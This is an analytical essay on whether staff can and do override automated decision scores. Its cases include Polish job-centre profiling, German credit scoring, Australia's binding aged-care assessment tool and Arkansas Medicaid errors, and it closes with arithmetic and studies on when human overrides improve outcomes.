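Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) writes in *How Context Matters* that research on why people fail to correct automated decisions has focused on the limits of human thinking. Her mixed-methods study of the Polish system looks instead at counsellors' working conditions and identifies four groups of factors that affected their oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Other research on the same system provides examples of each, although some belong in more than one group.

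The ministry described the profile as advice, but it also wanted job centres to make uniform decisions, and every override made them less uniform. The ministry's handbook allowed counsellors to change a profile if a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. This rule presented overrides mainly as a defence against dishonest claimants, but counsellors also needed them to correct the tool's mistakes.

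Counsellors had little time to disagree with a profile. In December 2014, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. The reform had added profiling to counsellors' duties but did not relieve the staff shortage. A justification that took five minutes to write would have roughly doubled the time spent on a case. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider profiles in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

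Managers also had financial targets. Job centres that got more people into work received extra money, which they could distribute to staff as bonuses. One manager encouraged counsellors to give profile II services to motivated people in profile I under the exception for justified cases, and called this "picking raisins". Job centres therefore gained from making exceptions for people who were likely to find work anyway. Moving someone out of profile III would have meant more work for the counsellor, with a lower chance of success.

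Counsellors' views of their profession also influenced whether they questioned the scores. Some believed that most people in profile III had registered only to get free health insurance. One counsellor was glad not to have to look after them because it left her more time for people she could help. Her office might see people in profile III only twice a year but met some in profile II every week. A counsellor with this view had little reason to question a score that also reduced her workload. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), many staff treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others working under the same rules used the profile as one part of a broader assessment.

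The technology made it easier to accept a profile than to change it. Counsellors had to type a justification only if they changed the profile, and they saw a notice, highlighted in green, that the system recorded every change. The eight pre-filled answers saved time, but a counsellor with a few minutes per person had little chance to ask whether, for example, the reasons for an old job refusal still applied.

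The ministry also refused to publish the scoring formula until a court ruled against the ministry in 2016. Without knowing the points for each answer, a counsellor could not tell whether an answer that fit someone poorly had put that person in the wrong profile.

### When following the score is the easier choice

A simple calculation shows how these pressures can turn advice into an instruction. Suppose a counsellor thinks there is a probability q that the score is wrong. She attaches a value v to getting the decision right, and an override costs her c in extra work. She faces blame K if she overrides a correct score and blame k if she follows a wrong one. Overriding is the better choice for her only if

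q > (v + K + c) / (2v + K + k)

The table measures everything in minutes of work that she would give up, with v = 10. All the amounts are invented.

| Situation | c | K | k | How sure she must be that the score is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra work and no blame | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Five-minute justification | 5 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| The same, with blame only for wrong overrides | 5 | 30 | 0 | 90% |
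| The same, with equal blame for following a wrong score | 5 | 30 | 30 | 56% |
| Twelve-minute justification, with blame only for wrong overrides | 12 | 30 | 0 | She never overrides |

In the last row, she follows the score even when she is certain it is wrong, although the score is still advisory under the rules and she has been paying attention throughout. Real counsellors do not calculate like this, but they know which choice will take longer and which one a supervisor might question.

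Making it somewhat harder to override a score may be justified. If counsellors are too confident in their own judgement, a higher threshold prevents bad overrides as well as good ones, and requiring a written reason makes it harder to favour a friend. Blaming staff only for bad overrides is harder to defend. A manager who reviews overrides but never samples the cases where staff agreed with the score will find only the mistakes staff make by rejecting it, and staff will learn to avoid those mistakes.

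### Changing the answers instead of the profile

The 2022 study found that Polish counsellors worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. They chose the answers from which the software calculated the profile, so they could influence the result. They did not have to justify their answers, and the system did not count their choices as changes to the profile.

Sometimes counsellors had no accurate answer to choose. When a homeless person explained what made it hard to find work, one counsellor selected "too much competition" if she thought the only problem was the lack of an address, and a lack of job-seeking and self-presentation skills if she thought the problem was hygiene. Other counsellors looked for a related problem that was on the list, such as poor health. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe a third approach, making sure that a homeless person ended up in profile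 III whatever the automatic score.

Counsellors therefore had more influence than the figure of 0.58 per cent suggests, but they did not always use it to help. Sending homeless people to profile III cut them off from the regular programmes, and these people could not see which answers the counsellor had selected. Overrides left a record and a written reason, so by making them unattractive, the ministry gave staff an incentive to exercise their judgement where nobody could check it. Anyone who later used the stored answers to evaluate the tool would also have relied on answers that staff knew did not fit.

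### Who can intervene in German consumer credit

Bank staff in Germany appear to have more practical freedom, at least by their own account. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Humboldt Institute (HIIG), covers consumer loans of up to about one million euros. It draws on a roundtable with 13 experts and later interviews with 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders. The table shows who can affect a decision under the traffic-light system and what restricts them.

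| Stage | Who can intervene | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any application | Managers and IT staff | Set the rules behind the green, yellow and red lights | The law, interest rates and the bank's business strategy |
| Application | Front-desk adviser | Help the applicant enter the right data, or start a manual process for an unusual case | Fixed data fields, and the expectation that staff follow a green or red light |
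| Yellow light | Risk analyst | Reassess the finances and decide largely independently | Incentives, fear of mistakes and a poor understanding of the system |

According to HIIG's other report on lending, front-desk staff had no authority to decide when the light was green or red. Züger and colleagues describe staff departing from the system's recommendation or bypassing it in special cases. Both accounts can be true if an adviser cannot change a red light but can persuade a colleague to handle the application manually. Whether she can get around the score in practice then depends on whether she recognises an unusual case and knows whom to ask.

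One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered those ten months, but the software treated him as having no income. An adviser who talks to him can explain this to a colleague, but if he applies online and the form has no free-text field, he may have no way to tell the bank. Züger and colleagues warn that further automation could leave applicants as the only people entering information into the system, with less help from staff.

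Even when staff have all the facts, incentives affect how they use them. An analyst may be more cautious if her promotion depends on accurate forecasts than if it depends on how much she lends. Staff who fear serious consequences for a single bad decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation, and they will not report weaknesses in the system if managers discourage criticism.

Many employees also misunderstood the technology. Front-desk staff who used the system every day called it AI, while managers explained that it consisted of simple rules. An employee who believes the software has learned from thousands of past loans has more reason to defer to its scores than one who knows that a manager wrote the rule and may not have thought of severance payments.

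Staff could become less able to reject scores if they lose skill. Züger and colleagues cite loss of skill as a known risk of automation, and their interviewees said that an experienced analyst quickly knows where to look in a file. If analysts see only yellow-light cases, they get less practice with ordinary good and bad loans. But the study did not track analysts' skills, so it cannot show whether they are declining. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on welfare automation, reports a related strain on caseworkers, who must keep adapting to new systems while their tasks and responsibilities change.

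The German study provides no count of overrides like the one from Poland. Many interviewees regarded human expertise as superior, and staff who take pride in their judgement may overestimate how often they use it. Their freedom to reject scores could also hurt applicants. One adviser complained that colleagues refused a sound customer because another borrower in the same industry had once defaulted.

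### Does the human decide?

A credit-risk expert told the researchers that the rating was only one factor and that people made the decisions. Whether this is true depends on what the employee would have done if the evidence had been different. In an invented example, a bank requires an employee to confirm every refusal its software recommends. Greta, Heike and Ilse each handle an applicant with no current income and confirm the refusal.

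Greta checks whether the applicant has other money to live on and finds none. If she had found a severance payment, she would have approved the loan. So she has made the decision, even if she agrees with the software in nearly every case.

Heike has access to the same documents, but checking them would make her miss her daily target, and her manager questions every override. She confirms the refusal without looking for a severance payment. If she noticed one, she would probably still confirm the refusal to avoid an argument. She would override an obvious and serious mistake, so the claim that she decides is partly true. In doubtful cases, the target and her manager's expected reaction largely determine her decision before she opens the file.

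Ilse sees a red light and an income of zero. She has plenty of time and nobody would punish her for overriding the software, but the bank does not show her the applicant's documents. She may have good grounds to trust the software because it is usually right, but she has no way to judge this applicant herself, so the claim that the human decides is false in her case.

In all three cases, the bank's records show that an employee confirmed the refusal. To tell the employees apart, the bank would have to look at cases where the documents contradict the recommendation. Greta would usually override it, Heike rarely would, and Ilse would only by luck. Training in automation bias would not solve the problem for Heike or Ilse. Heike needs more time and a manager who examines wrongful refusals as closely as overrides, while Ilse needs to see the documents.

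Official descriptions of a system often cover only staff's formal freedom to reject its output. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined a Dutch city's public register of algorithms. The register's entry for Avola, a tool that applies the legal rules on welfare eligibility, describes caseworkers' discretion over the final decision. In interviews and workshops, eight participants from the municipality, ombudsman offices and civil society groups helped identify hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including wrongful decisions that people could not contest.

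According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Heike could have the competence, training and authority but still lack the support to use them.

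## Scores that staff are not allowed to change

A home-care assessor in Australia may have the time that Heike lacked and the evidence that Ilse lacked, and know that a score is wrong, but she still has to accept it because it is binding. She is not showing automation bias, because she has not given the score more weight than it deserves and may even think it is worthless.

Staff who must accept every score agree with the tool every time, however carefully they read the file, so an outsider could easily mistake them for staff who defer to it by choice. Training might make them better at spotting errors, but they would still have to accept every score. The agency also loses the record it would have if staff could override scores and give reasons, which would show managers where the tool tends to fail. Instead, it learns of the tool's mistakes mainly from the people harmed by them, and only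 if those people complain.

### How the tool sets a funding level

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, which the government made mandatory for home-care assessments in November 2025, produces a binding score. The assessor records answers about mobility, memory and daily living, and can also use eleven clinically validated tests and questionnaires on topics such as depression and incontinence.

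Under freedom-of-information law, the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released internal documents that explain how the algorithm uses the answers. It considers three things:

1. the person's functional abilities, such as whether they can wash and dress;
2. how well their current help meets their needs;
3. "compounding factors", which make their situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and similar help.

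In October 2025, an official told colleagues by email that the Aged Care Rules leave out the regression equations for the compounding factors. A regression takes its weights from data, so the tool is less rule-based than Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* suggests by calling it a "rules-based algorithm". The official also wrote that the algorithm was not a "black box" and that independent experts could examine it.

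The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing lists eight levels of ongoing support and three short-term classifications, including one for people with three months or less to live. The eight levels are worth between 10,731 and 78,106 Australian dollars a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. An error of one level changes a person's budget by 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year. Even the smallest gap is about half of the level 1 budget.

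A separate algorithm sets each person's priority, which affects how long they wait after approval. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* describes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. A wrong priority could harm someone in her position as much as a wrong level of help.

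### What the 22,002 assessments tested

The department often defends the algorithm by saying that it is based on data from over 22,000 assessments. The data came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023, in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments with the new questions. The trial's main aim was to collect a large sample for refining the classification system.

The department hired the actuarial firm Taylor Fry to review the trial data. The firm examined whether the data were complete, whether the questions measured what they were supposed to measure, and whether the sample might over-represent people with high or low needs. It did not review the models that the department built from the data. In its report, one of the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing documents, Taylor Fry says its opinion mainly concerns a classification system that runs alongside funding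 assessments and does not determine funding directly. The firm considered it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it affect funding. It wrote that it was "out of scope for us to examine" whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

Taylor Fry also urged the department not to rely solely on its opinion. The firm then understood that the department would test the model extensively and use the results to decide how much responsibility a human would keep.

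The sample is also smaller for some conditions. Assessors used each of the two incontinence scales and the depression scale with fewer than 3 per cent of participants, or fewer than about 660 people. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most participants did not meet the criteria for those tests. Assessors also rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important.

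A stronger test would compare the tool's results with the care people actually need. According to Hindustan Times, the best method is to assess many people, record the services they receive and check whether those services lead to good results for people with different levels of need. The article says there is no public evidence that anyone has done this for the Australian tool. Instead, experts used people's answers to estimate how much support each person would need. A tool built on such estimates can, at best, reproduce those experts' typical judgement.

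According to the article, errors in the eleven tests also compound when the tool combines their results. If each test were right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all eleven would be right for only 57 per cent of people. The real effect should be smaller, because assessors rarely need all eleven and one wrong result may not move a person to another level.

The department later cited a second body of evidence, more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it had used to revise the algorithm. But Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that it emerged at a parliamentary hearing that the algorithm had never been trialled before its launch. Both accounts can be true because, although the department tried out the questions and collected many answers, neither exercise tested the final algorithm with assessors who had no power to correct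 it.

### How the recommendation became an order

Assessors had expected to be able to override the tool. HelloCare (2026) reports that they had been told they could apply clinical judgement to its results. But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* describes evidence at a Senate hearing that the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove that power. The decision came well over a year before Support at Home began.

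The department's documents show that it planned to break the news on 31 October 2025, the day before the launch, in an announcement about a new edition of the assessment manual. Overrides remained possible only for short-term pathways, transition care and residential care, so assessors should not use one to move a person from, for example, level 3 to level 4.

In talking points for calls to the organisations that employ assessors, officials also wrote that the tool's result "must be accepted" if an assessor planned to recommend ongoing home support. The department based this on section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which it read as not allowing a different level. It made no exception for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, although assessors could use culturally appropriate tests for them. It planned to monitor overrides and raise any improper ones with the organisations as part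 of managing their contracts, but promised to start with a "supportive and educational approach".

HelloCare reports that Lynda Henderson, a consultant in the group that designed the tool, said the finished system fundamentally betrayed the group's intentions. Her objection shows that at least one designer meant the tool to aid a person who could disagree with it, though it does not show that the levels are wrong.

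### The case for binding the assessor

The government's main argument is that fixed levels treat people equally. If assessors can change levels, a person's budget may depend on which assessor visits. Suppose two assessors each see 100 people with the same needs, and one raises 20 of them by a level while the other raises none. Neighbouring levels differ by an average of about 9,600 dollars a year, so those 20 people would receive about that much more than others with the same needs. Families who argue well might also gain at the expense of those who do not.

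Money is also limited, which the department cites as a reason for standardising decisions. More than 390,000 people were receiving ongoing packages in June 2026. If overrides moved 5 per cent of them up one level, it would cost about an extra 188 million dollars a year. Under a fixed budget, other people would have to wait longer.

Reported underspending weakens this argument from scarcity, at least for last year. HeadTopics reports that Rebekha Sharkie, a member of parliament, said the government had underspent by 1.4 billion dollars. Aged Care Minister Sam Rae blamed the underspending on providers' limited capacity. If he is right, the system was short of capacity rather than money, and people given higher levels might not have been able to use their full budgets.

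The argument from equal treatment has a different weakness, because a binding algorithm gives people with the same answers the same level of support even when their needs differ. Someone with motor neurone disease, which can destroy the ability to move within months, may give the same answers about mobility today as someone with stable arthritis. If the tool gives too little weight to how fast the disease progresses, it leaves the person with motor neurone disease with too little help. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr raised the case of a person with the disease who had sought additional support. On 3 June 2026, the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to identify their cases as urgent. The government accepted that this group needed different treatment, but it provided this through another general rule rather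 than by giving assessors discretion.

The department also argues that assessors still exercise clinical judgement when they choose the answers. Rae told parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", according to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026). This is partly true, because an assessor who watches a person struggle out of a chair must judge whether they need occasional or constant help, and a careless answer can produce the wrong level. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department has attributed wrong results to such mistakes.

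But an assessor who can use her judgement only on the answers cannot correct the score when every answer is accurate and the algorithm gives one of them too little weight. She may also know something relevant that no question covers, such as that the daughter who provides most of the care is about to move away. At the Senate hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what assessors were for if they could not override the tool and it did not use their qualitative comments.

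### The temptation to change the answers

An assessor who cannot change the level can still change the answers used to calculate it. In an invented example, the cut-off between levels 3 and 4 is 40 points, and a man scores 38. His assessor is sure he needs level 4. He needs "some help" with washing, but if she records "a lot of help", he gains 3 points and moves to level 4. If a colleague assessed him and recorded his needs accurately, he would stay at level 3.

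In that case, the binding rule has failed to prevent unequal treatment, which was its justification. Polish job-centre counsellors chose convenient answers even though they could override their tool, so Australian assessors, who cannot, have a stronger incentive to do the same. As in Poland, answers chosen this way would be harder to check than recorded overrides, and they would distort the data that the department uses to monitor the algorithm.

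Whether a ban on overrides makes decisions more equal depends on how much assessors change their answers in response. Suppose that, with overrides allowed, 10 per cent of people with identical needs end up at a different level from the rest because assessors answer differently, and another 8 per cent because assessors override, for a total of 18 per cent. A ban removes the 8 per cent. If assessors then adjust their answers so that the 10 per cent rises to 15, the ban reduces the total by only 3 percentage points. If that figure rises to 20, people with identical needs are treated less equally than before.

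No published figures show how often Australian assessors adjust answers, and many may refuse to record something they know to be false. The department could check for adjusted answers by looking for an unusual number of people just above a cut-off and few just below, which would suggest that assessors were steering the result. It could also send two assessors to the same people independently and compare their answers.

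### What the review requests show

An older person who disagrees with a level has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider. Liao reports 989 requests for review since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old assessment system. That is roughly 141 requests a month over about seven months, ten times the earlier rate of 14. Part of the rise may come from a change in the number of assessments or publicity about the algorithm.

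The department had finalised 606 of the requests by early June 2026, but the outcomes Liao lists add up to only 541.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Outcome not given | 65 |
| Total finalised | 606 |

Reviewers changed the original decision in 59 per cent of the 224 requests that clearly ended in a decision either way. If the missing 65 were also decided on the merits, the true share would be between 46 per cent (if reviewers upheld all 65 original decisions) and 68 per cent (if they changed them all).

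None of these percentages is the tool's error rate. Errors should be more common among people who ask for a review than among everyone assessed, because people are more likely to ask when they have good grounds. But many people with a wrong level may never ask. Hindustan Times notes that they often do not know the reasoning behind their level and may find the process cumbersome and stressful. More than a third of the finalised requests were withdrawn, and the published figures do not show whether those people gave up or got what they wanted some other way.

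The figures also don't show whether the assessor's answers or the algorithm was at fault. If a reviewer changed a level because an assessor had overlooked a fall, the department is right to blame the input. But the algorithm was at fault if the answers were accurate and the level was still unsuitable. Counting corrected answers separately from other changes would help settle the argument.

### The Ombudsman's findings

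In April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the investigation and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

Anderson published his findings on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. He agreed with the department that current law does not let assessors replace the algorithm's decisions, but he considered this a defect in the law. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission, one on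 explaining automated decisions and one on having a body to audit them.

Anderson gave the trials little weight as evidence for the present system because they involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* adds that he thought the department's public statements gave the impression that the trials and consultations concerned the current model. He found no meaningful consultation on that model. He also criticised the department for not checking whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. This weakens the government's own case, because a system that relies on clinical judgement in the answers needs qualified people to give them.

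Anderson said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box", although the official had told colleagues a year earlier that it was not one. They disagreed partly because the official meant that experts could inspect the equations if the department showed them, while Anderson was concerned with what the public could find out. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

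His investigation did not test whether the levels were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Some press coverage gives a stronger impression. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he had raised serious questions about the results, "many of which were inappropriate". Complaints can be evidence that unsuitable results occur, but only an independent clinical evaluation could show how common they are.

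One of Anderson's ten recommendations was to change the law so that the delegate, the official who makes the formal decision, could replace the algorithm's result if it was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases.

### Parliament's answer and the government's

The Senate had already voted for an override. On 2 July 2026, it passed the Restoring Human Override bill, as the Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) announced. The Greens sponsored it together with the opposition Coalition and Pocock, and the governing Labor Party voted against it. The bill would make three changes, according to Aged Care Insite and Liao:

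- Qualified assessors could change the tool's result when their clinical judgement contradicts it.
- Decision notices would have to explain how the department had used the tool.
- Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm was wrong could ask for a reassessment.

A bill also needs the approval of the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. In November, a Senate committee examining Support at Home was still asking for an immediate change to the law. Its interim report made 19 recommendations, one of which was to let clinicians override both the funding algorithm and the priority algorithm. Senators argued that the tools often underestimate need.

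The government prefers to keep the algorithm binding at the first assessment and review unusual cases afterwards. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Rae promised in July to develop some form of human oversight for contested decisions. The department's process for complex cases lets assessors refer results that do not match a person's needs, but Liao says they can change only what goes into the system, and the algorithm still decides the funding. If so, the process can correct wrong answers in an assessment but does little about wrong weights in the algorithm. On 16 October the government announced a closer review of certain decisions, and it expects to open a route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. An independent review of the funding and priority algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year.

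The choice between the two plans depends on how common unsuitable results are and who can best recognise them. If they are rare, a central team can handle them consistently, and most people lose nothing from a binding score. If they are common, the team will develop its own backlog, and frail people will have to wait for it to confirm on paper what the assessor saw at their home. According to HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*, critics of the new mechanism for complex needs say it lacks flexibility at the point of assessment.

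Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) points out that the committee's proposal to allow overrides would not repair the algorithm either. Anyone the tool underrated would keep the wrong level unless their assessor noticed the error. However, the recorded overrides could help the department find and correct the fault.

### When the law allows discretion and the software does not

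Changing the law may not be enough, as an earlier Australian case shows. The Targeted Compliance Framework sets penalties for jobseekers who miss compulsory tasks, such as applying for a certain number of jobs. A jobseeker who misses a task without a valid reason may receive a demerit point. Jobseekers with enough points enter a penalty zone, after checks on whether the tasks are within their abilities. The first penalty there costs them one week's payment, and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, and they must then wait four weeks and apply again.

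The law originally required officials to reduce or cancel the payment of someone who had persistently missed tasks without a reasonable excuse. In April 2022, parliament amended the law to let officials decide whether to do so, and required them to consider the jobseeker's circumstances before cancelling a payment. For example, a person might have no reasonable excuse for missing an appointment but face eviction if the payment stopped.

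The computer system kept cancelling payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how 964 people lost their payments without anyone considering their circumstances, which the new law required. The head of the employment department paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024, more than two years after the amendment. Another 45 people then lost their payments automatically under a different section of the law, until the department paused those cancellations in September.

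The affected people had little money to fall back on. The lowest rate the Ombudsman lists was 715.10 dollars a fortnight, so a four-week wait cost them at least 1,430 dollars.

The Ombudsman found that the cancellations were unlawful and that neither agency's quality checks had caught the error. The department that drafted the amendment had not consulted enough with its own operational staff or with Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments. Both agencies accepted all seven of his recommendations, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025).

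Home-care assessors have an override button but no legal authority to use it on the level. Officials in the compliance system had the legal authority to override the software, but it cancelled payments without giving them the chance. If the override bill becomes law, the health department will therefore also have to change its manuals, training and monitoring, or assessors may go on accepting every level.

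### Coding errors in Arkansas

The US state of Arkansas used a binding score that contained plain programming mistakes. Before 2016, nurses there used their judgement to set how many hours of home care a disabled person received under Medicaid. Then the state introduced an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on a long questionnaire, and each group got a fixed number of hours. The nurses still asked the questions but could no longer decide the hours.

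Colin Lecher described the results in The Verge in 2018. An assessment under the new system cut the help that Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, received from 56 hours a week to 32. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas who represented people in the same position, began collecting absurd results, such as an assessment that recorded no foot problems for a person because they were an amputee.

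De Liban's clients sued, and the litigation revealed two coding errors. The software company had installed a version of the algorithm that failed to account for diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. In both cases the software did not calculate what its designers had intended, so these were errors regardless of how much care one thinks someone deserves.

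In 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from cutting the plaintiffs' hours under the new system. It did so because the state had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the change.

The software made the same errors for everyone with the same recorded condition. A nurse who saw that a client with diabetes had received too few hours could not add any, and she had no way of knowing that other clients in the same position had the same problem. People checked the calculation itself only when a lawsuit forced them to.

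## When human correction of a score improves the decision

If the nurses in Arkansas had been free to add hours, they could have helped clients whose needs the software underestimated, but they could also have changed results that were right. Whether overrides do more good than harm depends on how often they correct a real mistake and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### The arithmetic of overrides

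In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a wrong score removes an error and overriding a correct one creates an error. If staff override n scores, and a share h of those scores were wrong, then

change in errors = n × (1 − h) − n × h = n × (1 − 2h)

Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them correct a mistake. Suppose a score is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and staff override it in 80. If 50 of the overrides correct a mistake and the other 30 spoil a correct result, errors fall to 80. If only 30 correct a mistake and the other 50 spoil a correct result, errors rise to 120.

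The better the score, the harder it is to get above one half. Let e be the share of scores that are wrong, c the share of wrong scores that staff override, and f the share of correct scores that they override. Overrides reduce errors only if

c / f > (1 − e) / e

When a score is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, staff improve decisions overall only if they are more than 4 times as likely to override a wrong score as a correct one. When it is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, they must be more than 19 times as likely. Staff who improved on a weak score can therefore start to make decisions worse when the institution installs a better one, even if they are as skilled as before.

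All this assumes that both errors cost the same. If they don't, an override is worth making when

h > cost of the error it may create / (cost of the error it may create + cost of the error it may remove)

The lender from the earlier examples earns 100 on a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default. The last column of the table also includes the borrower's gain of 200 from a loan she repays and her harm of 300 from a default.

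| Override | Share that must be right, counting only profit | Share that must be right, counting the borrower too |
|---|---|---|
| Approving someone the score would refuse | 90% | 80% |
| Refusing someone the score would approve | 10% | 20% |

Suppose the bank's officers override the score 100 times. They approve 40 people it would have refused, of whom 34 repay, and refuse 60 it would have approved, of whom 15 would have defaulted. The approvals are right 85 per cent of the time but lose the bank 2,000, while the refusals are right only 25 per cent of the time but save it 9,000. The bank is 7,000 better off, although fewer than half of the overrides were right and 45 people who would have repaid were refused loans. When the borrowers' gains and harms are also counted, the approvals have a net benefit of 3,000 and the net benefit of the refusals falls to 4,500.

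In social support, by contrast, wrongly refusing help is often the worse error. If an agency considers turning away an entitled family four times as bad as paying a family that is not entitled, it should allow overrides in a family's favour when more than 20 per cent of them are right, but allow overrides against a family only when more than 80 per cent are.

### Staff who did worse than the algorithm

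It is hard to measure whether real caseworkers pass these tests, because those who override often may have more difficult clients. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) avoids this problem by studying the Swedish Public Employment Service, where newly registered jobseekers book a remote meeting and cannot choose their caseworker, so assignment is largely random. An algorithm predicts how likely each jobseeker is to find work, then recommends a support programme for those at highest risk of long-term unemployment and independent job search for the rest. The caseworker makes the decision, and must record a reason for rejecting a recommended programme.

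Rambjer used records from 2022 to check whether the programmes went to the people who needed them most. She measured the employment rate among jobseekers left to search on their own. If the places go to those at highest risk, most of the others should find work unaided, so with the same number of places, a higher rate means a closer match with need. Caseworkers' departures from the algorithm lowered this rate by 1.3 percentage points, or 2.2 per cent. Only 20 per cent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm.

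The algorithm's side of the comparison is an estimate. Nobody can observe how people on a programme would have managed without it, so Rambjer extrapolated from differences between caseworkers who gave out many places and those who gave out few.

On average, employment was lower where caseworkers departed from the algorithm more often, so they were not generally giving up some of the match with need to help people who would benefit more. The exception was caseworkers whose choices matched need less well than the algorithm's, because the people they sent to programmes had higher employment. These caseworkers may have spotted who would benefit, or they may have picked people who would have found work anyway.

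Poor forecasting does not seem to explain everything. When caseworkers rejected a programme because they thought the person would soon find work, the people they exempted did better than a random selection would have. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers were also pursuing other aims. But a caseworker can do better than random selection and still forecast less well than the algorithm.

One of those aims may have been balance between groups. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers shifted places towards natives. Employment then fell among natives and stayed the same among immigrants. The Swedish caseworkers also had little chance to learn anything that was not already in the algorithm's data, since they made the decision after a remote meeting and jobseekers had no personal caseworker.

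*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) describes a randomised experiment in which algorithmic underwriting of car loans also outperformed human underwriting, earning 10.2 per cent more profit per loan with a 6.8 per cent lower default rate. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse as loans became riskier and more complex. The gap was also wider at thresholds where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's, for example because an underwriter can win a customer by charging too little.

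The 2020 working paper by Jansen and colleagues reports a sample of 140,000 randomly assigned applications. It also reports that the machine charged higher interest, so some of the extra profit came from borrowers. The experiment compared people with a machine, but did not test whether people who see the machine's recommendation can improve on it.

Liu offers an explanation for such results in a University of Chicago dissertation on small-business lending. A machine-learning model processed the coded facts about an applicant much better than loan officers did, mainly because the officers had limited attention and overreacted to striking figures in the accounts. If so, a bank gains little by asking an officer to weigh the same facts again, and the officer has to contribute something the model does not have.

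### Lenders who knew their customers

Suppliers who let business customers pay later are also lenders, and they may know things about a customer that no database contains. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested whether this knowledge helps. They worked with Credit2B, a company whose neural network predicts late payment and gives suppliers a credit score and a recommended credit line for each customer. The sample contained 428 suppliers and nearly 500,000 customers. The researchers randomly gave half of the suppliers an on-screen slider, set to the recommended credit line, which they could adjust to reflect their expertise and private information.

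Suppliers with the slider used it, and their departures from the recommended credit lines grew 18 per cent more than those of suppliers without it. They moved credit between customers without lending more in total, usually making small cuts for some and larger increases for others. The customers given more credit tended to justify the decision, and payment behaviour and credit scores improved more across these suppliers' portfolios than across the others'.

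The reduction in credit risk came only from very opaque private firms, which had neither public accounts nor social media pages. For listed companies, and for private ones with a social media presence, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. The model had apparently already captured most of the available information about these companies.

When several suppliers were competing for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but saw larger increases in future orders. Judged by repayment alone, their adjustments were mistakes, but a supplier that gains enough sales may find the risk worthwhile. The model predicted only late payment, so it didn't account for the sales that the suppliers were partly pursuing.

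The experiment was short. Suppliers without the slider could still depart from the recommended credit lines, so it compared more discretion with less. One of its measures of success was the customer's later credit score, which is itself a forecast. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board, as the paper discloses.

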